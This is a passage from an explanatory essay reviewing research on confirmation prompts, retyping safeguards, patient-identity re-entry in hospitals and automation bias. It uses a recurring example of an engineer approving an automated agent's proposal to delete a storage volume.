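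Later research on cookie notices has looked at what people remember and regret as well as what they click. The field study *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) varied the notices that 82,890 visitors saw on a German shopping site. Visitors were more likely to respond to a notice in the lower left of the screen, so a prompt's position affects whether people respond to it. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) found that people who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than a control group did. They were also less able to recall their choices and regretted them more often.

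### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup in London overrode hundreds of warnings, most of which were out of sight. According to *All fingers and thumbs*, an account of the case by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth US$58 million but made a slip and entered the figure in the field for the number of units instead of the one for the value. The order system created a basket worth US$444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

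According to the final notice from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024), the trader then saw a pop-up at 08:56 titled "Trade Limit Warning". It listed 711 messages, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Some of the messages were hard blocks, which nobody at the desk could override. The others were soft warnings, which the software let the trader override without scrolling through them. The trader overrode them all without noticing the error.

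Two hard blocks stopped US$248 billion of the basket, more than half of it, without anyone having to read anything. A second pop-up, "Final Trade Confirmation", then gave a total value for the shares in the basket, which the trader could have compared with the US$58 million they had in mind. But it appeared right after the trader had dismissed the first pop-up, and the sale went ahead.

Habituation may have contributed, since a desk that trades large baskets presumably sees limit warnings often. But the design of the first pop-up would be enough to explain the override. Hardly anyone would read 711 messages, even the first time, and the length of the list made it harder to see that a single error had caused them. If the software had asked the trader to type the total value of the sale before displaying it, the trader would probably have typed 58 million, which would not have matched the software's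 figure.

Citigroup's controls blocked US$255 billion, according to the FCA's public statement. The remaining US$189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day, and the firm sold US$1.4 billion of shares in error on European markets. The FCA criticised the firm for having no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, for letting the trader override a pop-up without reading all of it, and for monitoring that was too slow to escalate the alerts. It fined the firm £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large banks and investment firms, fined it a further £33.9 million, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA's case covered weaknesses in the firm's trading controls from April 2018 to May 2022, according to Mondo Visione's *The UK Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) Fines Citigroup Global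 Markets Limited* (2024).

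## Experiments in which people had to retype the critical information

A dialog that stays locked until people type part of its text prevents them from clicking straight through. In 2012 and 2013, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft tested whether the typing also makes people notice what the text says. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments with about 3,700 participants in total. They compared retyping with less demanding ways of drawing attention to the same text, including a delay, a mouse movement and coloured highlighting.

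Each security dialog had one line that should have determined the participant's choice, just as the volume's name should determine whether someone approves a deletion.

### A fake publisher name

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They believed they were being paid a dollar to review three browser games. The researchers secretly ran the site that hosted the third game. The site displayed a message that the game needed a new version of Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plug-in, then simulated a download and showed what looked like a Windows installation dialog. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for half of the participants and, for the other half, as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with a doubled "i" and zeros for the letter "o". Each participant saw one dialog, in one of 12 designs.

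In the retyping design, a text field appeared when the participant moved the mouse to the install option. The option stayed locked until they typed the publisher's name, and they could not paste it. They could cancel without typing anything.

The name was shown on the screen, as it is on GitHub, so the software could not detect the fake by comparing what people typed with the name shown. Retyping could only have helped by making people look at the name.

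With the plain dialog, 53 of 87 people (61%) installed the fake software and 64 of 101 (63%) installed the genuine version, so the false name made almost no difference. Among those who had to retype the name, 31 of 96 (32%) installed the fake software and 50 of 84 (60%) installed the genuine version. Retyping roughly halved the rate of fake installations and hardly changed the rate of genuine ones. Avoiding the effort of typing would not explain this result alone, because it should have lowered both rates.

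Afterwards the researchers asked participants to pick the publisher's name from a list that included both spellings. Combining the answers with what people did gives four groups among those who saw the fake name:

| | Plain dialog (87 people) | Retyping (96 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the fake name and refused | 23 | 36 |
| Identified the fake name and installed | 9 | 23 |
| Did not identify it and refused | 11 | 29 |
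| Did not identify it and installed | 44 | 8 |

The last row shows the biggest change. Half of the people with the plain dialog installed the fake and could not name its publisher afterwards, compared with 8 of the 96 who had to retype. Those 8 had just typed the misspelled name, zeros included, and still could not pick it out. Aza Raskin worried that people would copy a name without thinking about it, and he was right about these 8, but they were a minority of the 31 who typed the name and installed the fake.

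Some participants may have realised that the dialog was fake. Excluding those who said so made no noticeable difference to the results. Others may not have wanted Silverlight from any source, but random assignment should have spread them evenly across the designs. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also mention that some researchers worry that Mechanical Turk workers are less conscientious than people in a laboratory.

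### People who knew and installed anyway

Retyping also increased the number of people who identified the fake name but installed the software anyway, from 9 of 87 to 23 of 96. Among everyone who could identify the name, 72% refused with the plain dialog and 61% with retyping. These groups are not fully comparable, because people who spot a false name without help are probably warier to begin with, but the comparison provides no evidence that typing a name makes people more likely to act on what they notice. Of the three conditions for catching a bad action, retyping improved reading, but many of the additional people who read the name then failed to recognise the danger or to refuse.

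The list question does not distinguish between those two failures. A person may remember an odd spelling without knowing that it points to a different company. Others knew something was wrong but had a reason to go ahead. In pilot tests, people who installed the software after noticing the errors often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. The researchers therefore added a sentence to the plain dialog saying that the program was too new for antivirus software to recognise. With that sentence, 40 of 93 people (43%) installed the fake, compared with 61% without it, while installations of the genuine version stayed about the same. The decrease was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Bravo-Lillo (2014), in his doctoral thesis *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, adds that some people may have installed suspicious software just to see what would happen.

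In a 2011 paper with the same title as the thesis, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested four existing warnings and two redesigned versions of each on 733 people. Some of the redesigns improved people's understanding and their motivation to respond. Motivation seemed to predict the safest choice better than understanding did. However, the researchers could not show that people responded differently to high and low risks.

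Similarly, an engineer who retypes "orders-prod" and notices the missing "-test" still needs a reason to believe that the difference matters more than finishing the clean-up.

### Fewer dangerous permissions, and fewer harmless ones

The second experiment used the same deception with 573 people, but this time the game asked for a permission. The harmless request was to store a cookie, a small file that a website uses to remember a visitor. The dangerous one was to access all files and folders on the computer.

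With the plain dialog, 41 of 81 people (51%) granted the dangerous permission and 47 of 82 (57%) granted the harmless one. When people had to retype the critical information, 2 of 28 (7%) granted the dangerous permission, and both could say afterwards what it was. But fewer people also granted the harmless one, 7 of 30 (23%).

Retyping had a catch rate of 93%, against 49% for the plain dialog, but it also led three-quarters of people to refuse a harmless request. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues therefore tested whether retyping reduced dangerous grants proportionally more than harmless ones, and found no significant advantage over the plain dialog (p = 0.20). Retyping was significantly better only when they limited the dangerous grants to those made by people who could not identify the permission (p = 0.014). Fewer than 30 people retyped the dangerous permission, too few to tell whether typing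 made people more discerning or only less willing to grant permissions.

It is unclear why harmless approvals fell here but not in the first experiment. Windows and its browsers did not normally show permission requests like this one, so participants may have been quicker to give up. The dangerous permission also took more words to describe than the harmless one, so part of the gap between 7% and 23% may come from the extra typing. Participants also had almost nothing to lose by giving up, since they had only been paid to try a game, whereas an engineer who needs a deletion done will put up with more.

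A longer wait had a similar drawback, because people granted fewer harmless permissions as well as fewer dangerous ones. One design locked the approve option while a yellow highlight moved towards the permission. The lock lasted five seconds for one group and ten for another. Dangerous grants fell from 10 of 37 people with the five-second lock to 7 of 37 with the ten-second lock, and harmless grants fell from 13 of 36 to 8 of 34.

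### A changed instruction in a familiar dialog

Nobody in these two experiments saw a dialog more than once. For the third, the researchers wanted people who had stopped paying attention, so they had 872 workers dismiss dialogs for five minutes, a task that Busse and colleagues later repeated. At first, only the "Yes" button worked. A status line showed the number of dialogs dismissed so far, written out in words, and the retyping group had to type that line each time.

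After two and a half minutes, the status line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish the study early, and the "No" button began to work. About 73% of the retyping group pressed it the first time they saw the instruction, compared with 14% of those with the plain dialog.

The people in the retyping group who missed the instruction to press "No" had to type it out before they could press "Yes", because "Yes" worked only once the typed text matched the status line. A few may have pressed "Yes" on purpose (one participant in the experiment said the task was fun), but most had probably copied the sentence without taking in its meaning.

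The 59-point gap between the groups probably overstates the benefit. Typing takes time, so the retyping group had seen a median of only 6 dialogs when the instruction appeared, while the plain group had seen 54. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues anticipated this problem and stopped the routine phase for another plain group after 22 dialogs. Only 13% of that group noticed the instruction, so the extra repetition from 22 to 54 dialogs made little difference, but 22 is still well above 6. People who must type a full sentence for every dialog also have a strong reason to try a new button, as the researchers acknowledge. They also acknowledge that they had to give up a realistic security setting to produce habituation within minutes.

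### Delay, swiping and highlighting

The same experiments tested several designs that required less effort from the user than retyping. One put the critical text in yellow on black, following a standard for physical warning signs. The moving highlight with a five-second lock appeared in all three experiments. In the swipe design, the user had to move the mouse across the text from left to right before the approve option would work. The table compares these designs with the plain dialog and retyping. The first three columns of figures come from the experiment with the publisher's name, and the last two from the one with repeated dialogs.

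| Design | Installed the fake | Installed the fake and could not identify it | Installed the genuine version | Noticed the changed instruction at once | Median time on last routine dialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61% | 51% | 63% | 14% | 1.1 s |
| Yellow on black | 39% | 32% | 65% | 15% | 1.0 s |
| Moving highlight and delay | 31% | 15% | 60% | 59% | 7.5 s |
| Swipe | 36% | 26% | 56% | 58% | 5.1 s |
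| Retyping | 32% | 8% | 60% | 73% | 15.9 s |

On a first encounter, making people wait worked as well as making them type. People who saw the moving highlight with a delay installed the fake at nearly the same rate as people who had to retype the displayed name, and both groups installed the genuine one at the same rate. More of the people who typed the name knew it afterwards, but they did not refuse the fake more often.

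The delay came with an animation that led the eye to the publisher's name, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of waiting. No group typed a fixed word such as "confirm", so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the benefit a fixed-word prompt would keep.

At first, the yellow-on-black text alone reduced fake installations to 39% without reducing genuine ones. After dozens of repetitions it made almost no difference, with 15% of people noticing the changed instruction, compared with 14% for the plain dialog. Testing a brightly coloured prompt only on new users would therefore give a misleadingly good result.

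Requiring an additional click helped even less. In one design in the publisher experiment, a small pop-up asked people to look at the publisher, but they could dismiss it by clicking "OK" without looking. Of the 97 people who were shown the fake name with this pop-up, 53 installed the software, and 45 of those could not identify the publisher.

Retyping had its clearest advantage after repetition, when it beat both swiping and the moving highlight with a delay by about 15 percentage points. Even that lead is uncertain, because neither difference was quite significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.067 for each). Retyping also took about three times as long per dialog as swiping. The first retyping took a median of 58 seconds and the first swipe 37, because both groups had to work out what to do. The status line people retyped was a whole sentence, though, and a volume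 name such as "orders-prod" would take much less time to type.

### Does retyping resist habituation?

Everyone in the third experiment had seen several dialogs before the instruction changed, so retyping might have slowed habituation or just worked better from the start. A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), added groups that had seen very few dialogs. Other groups saw 20 dialogs or kept answering them for 150 seconds.

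With the plain dialog, repetition cut the share of people who responded to the changed instruction to about a third of its earlier level. With retyping and swiping, the two designs that forced people to interact with the text, the share did not fall noticeably. Busse and colleagues report that 50 of 106 people followed the instruction after one routine plain dialog and 24 of 114 after twenty, compared with 61 of 106 and 59 of 107 with swiping. (The plain dialog's drop from 47% to 21% is smaller than threefold, presumably because the threefold figure includes the people who answered dialogs for 150 seconds.) With retyping, the share even rose with repetition, but people remained slow at it and many found it annoying. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues recommended swiping instead.

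When Busse and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019, swiping resisted habituation less well than it had originally. After one routine dialog, 51 of 93 people (55%) followed the instruction, but after twenty only 32 of 87 (37%) did. Swiping still beat the plain dialog at every level of repetition. It did better in their own version of the task, which offered cash bonuses, cancelling 15 of the 16 percentage points that repetition added to wrong acceptances. The evidence that swiping resists habituation is therefore mixed. Busse and colleagues did not test retyping, so the evidence that it resists habituation still comes from the original team's work.

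Retyping may stay effective longer than swiping, because a swipe, like a click, is much the same movement every time and can become a habit. In these experiments, the count in the status line went up with each dialog, so people had to look at the text to type it correctly. By the same reasoning, this protection should be lost when the text stays the same, as when a prompt always requires the word "delete" or when someone has to type the name of the same test volume every week to delete it.

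### Copying a code or comparing two

Typing offers a different kind of protection when the text comes from another source. In research on device pairing, Uzun and colleagues (2007), among others, distinguish two tasks a user might do when connecting devices wirelessly, such as a phone and a laptop. A nearby attacker may have placed their own device between the two. In one method, both screens display a short code and the user judges whether the codes match. In the other, one device displays a code and the user types it into the other device, which compares the codes.

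With the first method, a user who answers "yes, they match" without looking will pair the devices even if the codes differ. The codes always match in ordinary use, so nothing discourages this habit. When users must instead copy the code from the phone to the laptop, anyone who hasn't looked at the phone has nothing to type, and a random guess at a six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Carelessness then tends to produce a typing error, which stops the connection and makes the user try again. But if the designer also asks the user to confirm the result on the phone with a "yes", the user can again approve without reading.

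When a user pairs a phone with a laptop by typing the phone's code into the laptop, the laptop can detect a difference between the devices. Copying a name from a deletion prompt provides no such check, because the name always matches the command. Having an engineer type the name from a written work order would be much closer to pairing. Some hospitals use this approach by having staff re-enter a patient's identity.

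### Confirmation without typing

A recent experiment suggests that an ordinary confirmation can improve decisions even when people don't have to type anything. In *When Friction Helps*, Chen, Lougaris and colleagues (2026) had people play Connect Four against a computer, with every move recorded on a blockchain, a shared record whose entries nobody can take back. In one mode, players confirmed each move in a pop-up from their wallet, the program that signs blockchain transactions. In the other, the software signed every move automatically.

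In the main comparison, 39 people played both modes in a balanced order. They won 21.2% of their games with confirmation and 9.5% without it (p = 0.044). The researchers also used a computer search to score each move from 0 to 1 against the other legal moves, and the average was 0.698 with confirmation and 0.647 without (p = 0.022). An earlier group, whose mode was chosen purely at random for each game, showed differences in the same direction, but the difference in win rate was not statistically significant.

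The players had the opposite impression. On a seven-point scale, the 109 people who completed the survey rated their own performance 5.48 without confirmation and 3.61 with it. They also found confirmation more annoying and thought it made them more likely to make mistakes. A team that removes a prompt because its engineers say they work better without it could be making the same misjudgement.

In the first four games, 35 of the 109 players opened the pop-up, cancelled and chose another column, 66 times in total. The new move was better than the cancelled one in 30 cases, equally good in 21 and worse in 15, and the average score rose from 0.616 to 0.737. People did use the pop-up to correct themselves, but these figures don't measure how much of the overall benefit came from doing so, because people tend to cancel when they have already seen something better. Chen and colleagues did not record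 how long players thought about each move. The benefit could come from extra time, the sense of signing something final, or an interruption to automatic play.

These errors were mostly mistakes in Reason's sense, because the player dropped the disc in the intended column but the plan was poor. That is hard to reconcile with Norman's view that confirmations do little against mistakes. The explanation is probably that the board shows all the information a player needs to find a better move, so a pause gives them another chance to use that information. But the engineer who wrongly thinks "orders-prod" is a leftover gains nothing from looking at its name for longer. Chen and colleagues note that errors in real blockchain transactions, unlike those in the game, usually come from overlooking a fee or misreading what a permission covers. The Silverlight experiment is more relevant to errors of that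 kind.

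## Hospital trials of re-entering the patient's identity

Doctors who order drugs, scans and blood tests on a computer can choose the right treatment but enter it in the wrong patient's record. To prevent this, some hospitals have made clinicians re-enter part of the patient's identity before they can order anything. Thousands of people did this for months as part of their job, unlike the laboratory volunteers, who retyped a publisher's name for a few minutes and had little to lose.

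### How an order reaches the wrong patient

Suppose a doctor is about to order a sedative for the patient in bed 4 when a nurse asks her for a blood test for the patient in bed 9. She opens the second patient's record, orders the test, and then orders the sedative without switching back to the first record, so the order goes to the patient in bed 9. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), a review of 15 studies, cites one that attributed more than 80% of wrong-patient orders to interruptions and only 10% to picking the wrong item from a list.

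A doctor who opens the wrong patient's record makes a slip, much like an operator who shuts down the wrong server because several windows look alike. The doctor has a particular patient in mind, so the details she enters from memory won't match the open record. Someone approving a machine's choice may not have a particular target in mind.

The comparison with deletion also fails because the clinician starts every order herself and most orders destroy nothing. A blood test, for example, does no harm if the doctor cancels it before anyone draws blood. The Hospitalist reports that in one study of five emergency departments, 41% of the orders clinicians withdrew were for diagnostic procedures, 21% were for medications, and the rest were nursing and miscellaneous orders.

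Some identification errors are irreversible, though. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient in cardiac arrest whose team let him die because they had opened someone else's record, which contained a "do not resuscitate" order.

The hospital checks also differ in timing, because they appear when a clinician starts an ordering session, before she has written the order. They therefore confirm the target but not the action. She may also see them many times in a shift, so habituation should be a bigger problem for her than for an engineer who deletes a volume once a month.

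### Counting the errors that clinicians caught themselves

Hospitals used to learn about wrong-patient orders mainly from voluntary reports, which suggested about nine a year in an average hospital. Researchers now use the retract-and-reorder measure, which finds likely errors in the ordering system's records. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, it counts an order if the clinician withdraws it within 10 minutes and then places it for a different patient within the next 10. The doctor in the example would be counted once if she noticed the sedative in the wrong record, cancelled it and ordered it for the patient in bed 4 within those limits.

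The physician Jason Adelman and his colleagues developed the measure and checked it by telephoning clinicians soon after these events. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports that 170 of 223 events (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. Using the measure, the team estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University reports a rate of 58 per 100,000 orders and says that one clinician in six had made the error at least once.

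The measure counts near misses, which are errors that someone corrected before they reached the patient. If nobody notices the sedative in the wrong record, there is no withdrawal to count. An error that a nurse or pharmacist spots may also escape it, because the same clinician has to withdraw the order and place the new one. What the measure records is therefore a product:

rate of recorded events = rate of wrong-patient orders × share that the clinician corrects in time

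A safeguard can lower this rate by preventing errors, but it could also do so by making clinicians less likely to notice errors afterwards. In the studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, clinicians said they usually noticed errors by looking over the order after signing it. A clinician who has just entered a patient's initials may feel she has already checked the order and skip that review. If the safeguard prevented no errors but reduced the share corrected in time from 50% to 30%, recorded events would fall by 40%.

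Researchers who use the measure, including Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, argue that near misses and harmful errors have the same causes, so preventing one prevents the other. This is plausible for slips, since an interruption leads to the wrong record whether or not the doctor later notices. It hardly applies to mistakes, such as when a doctor confuses two patients' diagnoses and deliberately orders a drug for the wrong patient, because she has no reason to withdraw the order.

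### One click or three details

Between December 2010 and June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups. The first group ordered as usual. The second saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and could dismiss it with a single click. The third had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before they could use the order screen.

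The clinicians worked through 901,776 ordering sessions. Compared with ordering as usual, the odds ratio for a retract-and-reorder event was 0.84 with the one-click alert (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98) and 0.60 with re-entry (0.50 to 0.71). For events this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two groups' event rates, so the one-click alert reduced near misses by about 16% and re-entry by about 40% (Columbia University gives 41%).

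Re-entry clearly did better than clicking, since the two intervals don't overlap. Clicking had a small effect, and its interval includes a reduction of only 2%.

These figures may understate the true effect on errors. About a quarter of the events in the telephone check were not wrong-patient orders, and there is no obvious reason why a safeguard against such orders would affect the other events. If it left them unchanged, a 40% fall in all events would mean real errors fell by just over half. This adjustment assumes that clinicians noticed the same share of their errors in every group.

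The trial is the strongest evidence that re-entering a target's identity prevents slips, because it took place in ordinary work and assigned clinicians at random. It doesn't show which part of re-entry helps, since clinicians in the re-entry group had to spend more time, could not proceed with one click, and had to enter details that the software checked against the record.

### What other hospitals found

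Later studies varied the step and the setting. St. Barnabas Hospital in the Bronx asked emergency clinicians for the patient's initials and year of birth (*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, 2016). Green, Hripcsak and colleagues tested a dialog that clinicians could not close for 2.5 seconds (*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, 2015). Adelman, Aschner and Schechter studied neonatal intensive care units, where newborns are hard to tell apart by name (*Evaluating serial strategies for preventing wrong-patient orders in the NICU*, 2017).

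| Safeguard | Setting | Comparison | Fall in near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click on displayed identity | Four hospitals | Randomised groups | 16% |
| Re-entry of initials, gender and age | Four hospitals | Randomised groups | 40% |
| Re-entry of initials and birth year | One emergency department | Before and after, eight weeks | 35% |
| Confirmation after a 2.5-second delay | Five emergency departments | Before and after, with inpatients as a control | 30% |
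| Re-entry plus distinctive names | Neonatal intensive care | Against an earlier baseline | 61.1% |

The Bronx result agrees with the trial but is weak additional evidence. Near misses fell from an average of 6.125 a week to 4, equivalent to 49 and 32 events over eight weeks. Those counts are small enough that chance could account for much of the difference, and there was no parallel group to show what would have happened without the intervention.

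In the pilot, a clinician who entered the wrong initials or year saw a second alert and could correct a typing error. A second wrong entry blocked the order. During testing, a fault stopped clinicians who had misidentified a patient from placing any orders for that patient for the rest of the visit, including correct ones. The staff found and fixed the fault before launch.

A clinician could enter the patient's details correctly without thinking about the patient. The alert covered about three-quarters of the monitor and left those details visible in the header behind it. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* acknowledges that a clinician who copied them from there could pass the check with the wrong record open. GitHub's prompt has the same weakness. Still, copying the details can make people look at them. According to Garrod and colleagues, clinicians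 in the pilot said that re-entry had made them aware of a wrong patient before the software rejected anything.

Green and colleagues' dialog required no typing, yet near misses fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Inpatient wards, which served as a control, showed no comparable fall, so a general improvement across the hospitals probably doesn't explain it. The reduction is nearly twice that of the one-click alert in the randomised trial. The dialog's delay may be the reason. In the laboratory, a delay with a moving highlight worked as well as retyping on a first encounter. But emergency departments have more of these errors than other wards and interrupt their staff more, so we can't tell how much the delay contributed by comparing the two studies.

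All of these steps take time. Re-entry added 6.6 seconds per session in the randomised trial and 6.2 in the Bronx, where clinicians who knew the system needed only 4.0. Clinicians looked at Green and colleagues' dialog for 4.2 seconds on average, or 2.1 minutes per shift according to NEJM Journal Watch. Errors are rare, so the time spent per error prevented is much longer. Green and colleagues calculated that physicians spent 1.5 hours on dialogs for every near miss prevented, which works out at about 1,300 dialogs.

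A similar estimate is possible for re-entry. Clinicians at the four hospitals placed 3,281,544 orders during the trial, according to ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012), or about 3.6 per session. At the 2009 error rate, a 40% reduction would prevent about 23 wrong-patient orders in every 100,000. Entering the details for 100,000 orders would take about 50 hours, or a little over two hours for each error prevented. This estimate is rough because it combines an error rate from one year with an effect from another, but it suggests that preventing an error took no less time by typing than by waiting.

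### Newborns with nearly the same name

The largest reduction in the table comes from combining two measures. Hospitals usually gave newborns temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson", "Babygirl Johnson" and "Babygirl Jones". One of the measures added the mother's first name, which turned the first two into "Wendysgirl Jackson" and "Brendagirl Johnson". Adelman and colleagues' neonatal study found that, before either change, the odds of a wrong-patient order were 1.56 times as high in neonatal intensive care as elsewhere in paediatrics.

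Columbia University reports that a separate before-and-after study of the names alone, in a 50-bed unit, found a 36% reduction in the odds of a near miss. If the effects of the two measures multiply, re-entry must have contributed a reduction of about 39% to reach the total of 61.1%, which is very close to the 40% in the randomised trial. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the neonatal figures come from comparisons over time.

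The two measures may also depend on each other. Under the old scheme, all three of those babies have the initials B. J., the same gender and nearly the same age. If a unit asked for the same details as the randomised trial, a nurse practitioner who had opened the wrong baby's record could enter the intended baby's details and still pass the check. The new names make at least some of the initials differ, which helps the software detect a mismatch and helps staff tell the babies apart. Similarly, a team that wants a typed name to catch errors would do well to rename "orders-prod-test" before adding the prompt.

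### Whether the effect lasts

In the longest direct follow-up, which studied the delay, wrong-patient orders were 30% below their original rate at first and still 24.8% below it two years after the dialog appeared. The effect faded much less than it did within three weeks among the students in the app-store experiment.

The forced wait may have remained effective because practice doesn't let clinicians close the dialog any sooner. Staff turnover is another possible explanation. The Hospitalist reports that resident physicians, who are doctors in training, placed 51% of the orders, and some of those working two years later must have been new to the dialog. A department's rate can stay stable even as each person habituates, if newcomers keep replacing the people who have stopped reading. Other changes in the hospitals over the two years could also have helped.

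The randomised trial of re-entry lasted about seven months, and its result is a single average for the whole period. The effect did not vanish within weeks, or the average would have been much smaller. The average doesn't show whether clinicians still thought about the patient after a thousand entries or had learned to copy the header in four seconds.

### A photograph instead of a prompt

A hospital can also put the patient's photograph in the banner at the top of the record. Without having to click, type or wait, the clinician may notice that the photograph doesn't show the person she has just examined. Because the face changes from patient to patient, clinicians should become less habituated to it than to a dialog.

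In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) studied 2,558,746 orders placed in a Boston emergency department. Clinicians placed 23.3% of them with the patient's photograph on display. Near misses occurred in 133 per 100,000 of those orders and in 186 per 100,000 of the others. After adjustment for differences such as the severity of the patient's illness, the odds of a near miss were 43% lower with a photograph.

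The adjustment matters because nobody assigned the photographs at random. The sickest patients were less likely to have one, and clinicians made fewer wrong-patient errors with those patients, perhaps because they gave them more attention. The simple comparison therefore understates the benefit, if the adjustment captured the relevant differences. The effect was 35% when the researchers counted ordering sessions instead of single orders, and 23% across all of the hospital's orders.

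Rzewnicki and colleagues found 40% lower odds in three children's hospitals, again after adjustment. The overall rate fell by about a quarter after the hospitals fully introduced photographs, from 31.9 to 24.3 events per 100,000 sessions. But only 16.7% of sessions over the whole study had a photograph. Even if all of those came after the full launch, they would make up roughly a third of the later sessions, too few for a 40% effect to explain the whole decline. Something else probably also improved, or chance exaggerated the fall. The hospitals also took no photographs of babies under six months, so the method could not help the patients whose names are most alike.

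A randomised trial has since supported the observational results. Its main design, described in Montefiore Einstein's *Evaluating the Impact of Patient Photographs for Preventing Wrong-Patient Errors*, assigned clinicians to see the patient's photograph in the banner, in a pop-up that they had to answer, in both places or in neither. All three displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders, according to *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The effects of the banner and the pop-up did not differ significantly. Adelman, who led the trial, concluded that the pop-up's small extra benefit was probably not worth the alert fatigue.

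AHRQ does not give the size of these effects, and a difference that isn't significant may still be real. Even so, the result weakens the case for confirmation prompts, because requiring clinicians to respond added little when the display already made the target easy to recognise. The trial did not compare photographs with re-entry. For a cloud volume, the closest equivalent to a patient's photograph might be a permanent coloured banner on every screen that controls live data.

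### What the current guidance recommends

A US federal office publishes the SAFER Guides, a set of recommended practices for electronic health records. Weatherford and colleagues describe the 2024 revision of the guide on patient identification. The revised guide gives a "strong" grade to collecting photographs at registration and displaying them in several places in the record, making neighbouring names in a patient list look different, and scanning barcodes or radio tags on patients' wristbands at important points in their care.

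"Strong" means that studies, not necessarily randomised ones, have shown improvements. For photographs, Weatherford and colleagues cite a simulation and two large observational studies. Adelman and Salmasian worked on the research into photographs and also helped describe the revision, so the guidance is not an entirely independent judgement of that research.

Columbia University reports that the guide recommends entering a patient's initials before signing an order, based on the 2013 trial. However, Weatherford and colleagues do not include re-entry among the 14 practices in their summary of the revised guide. They do not say that re-entry failed, and the only practice they report deleting is a different one.

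The deleted practice limited clinicians to one open patient record at a time. A randomised trial and several observational studies found that this limit did not reduce wrong-patient orders. It had seemed sensible because doctors said they placed orders in the wrong record after switching between several. Clinicians reported working around the limit by using a colleague's login or giving orders aloud, which created new risks.

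Wristband scanning comes closest to an independent check, because it takes the identity from the patient's wrist rather than the record on the screen. In one analysis, tubes labelled for one patient but containing another's blood were less than a third as common in facilities with electronic identification as in those using manual methods. Staff can defeat this check too, by scanning a spare copy of the wristband away from the bedside. The software then finds a match even though nobody has looked at the patient, as it does when a clinician copies the initials from the header.

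## Automation bias when the machine has chosen the target

A clinician who re-enters a patient's initials normally has a patient in mind, whereas someone who approves an agent's deletion may know only which target the agent chose. Psychologists have studied people in a similar position since the 1990s, often in flight simulators where an automated aid gave instructions that were sometimes wrong.

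### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias leads to omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, a person fails to respond to a problem because the machine gave no alert. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite information that contradicts it.

Suppose the online shop's agent also monitors storage. If the agent fails to report that "orders-prod" is nearly full and the engineer doesn't look for herself, she makes an omission error. If it proposes deleting "orders-prod" and she approves, she makes a commission error. One prompt can involve both errors. Some software puts a red label on commands it classes as risky, and a reviewer may take a missing label to mean the deletion is safe.

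### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever they passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

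Half of the students had the aid, which announced these events and indicated which button to press. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Events | Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
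| 6 that the aid missed | No response | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | Instruction followed | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | Correct response | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| All 100 | Correct response | 88.67 | 83.68 |

All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six. Everyone in the group remembered the researchers saying that the gauges were accurate, so forgetting does not explain the errors. On average, the students also underrated the aid, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. People can evidently doubt a machine in general and still follow a particular instruction from it.

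The students with the aid still got more right in total. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the students without it on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. According to the 1999 paper's abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only for the events where the aid failed. An agent could likewise reduce a team's total number of errors while making the team more likely to approve the few bad deletions it proposes. Total errors are a poor measure for destructive actions, because losing the shop's live orders does far more harm than leaving some test data undeleted.

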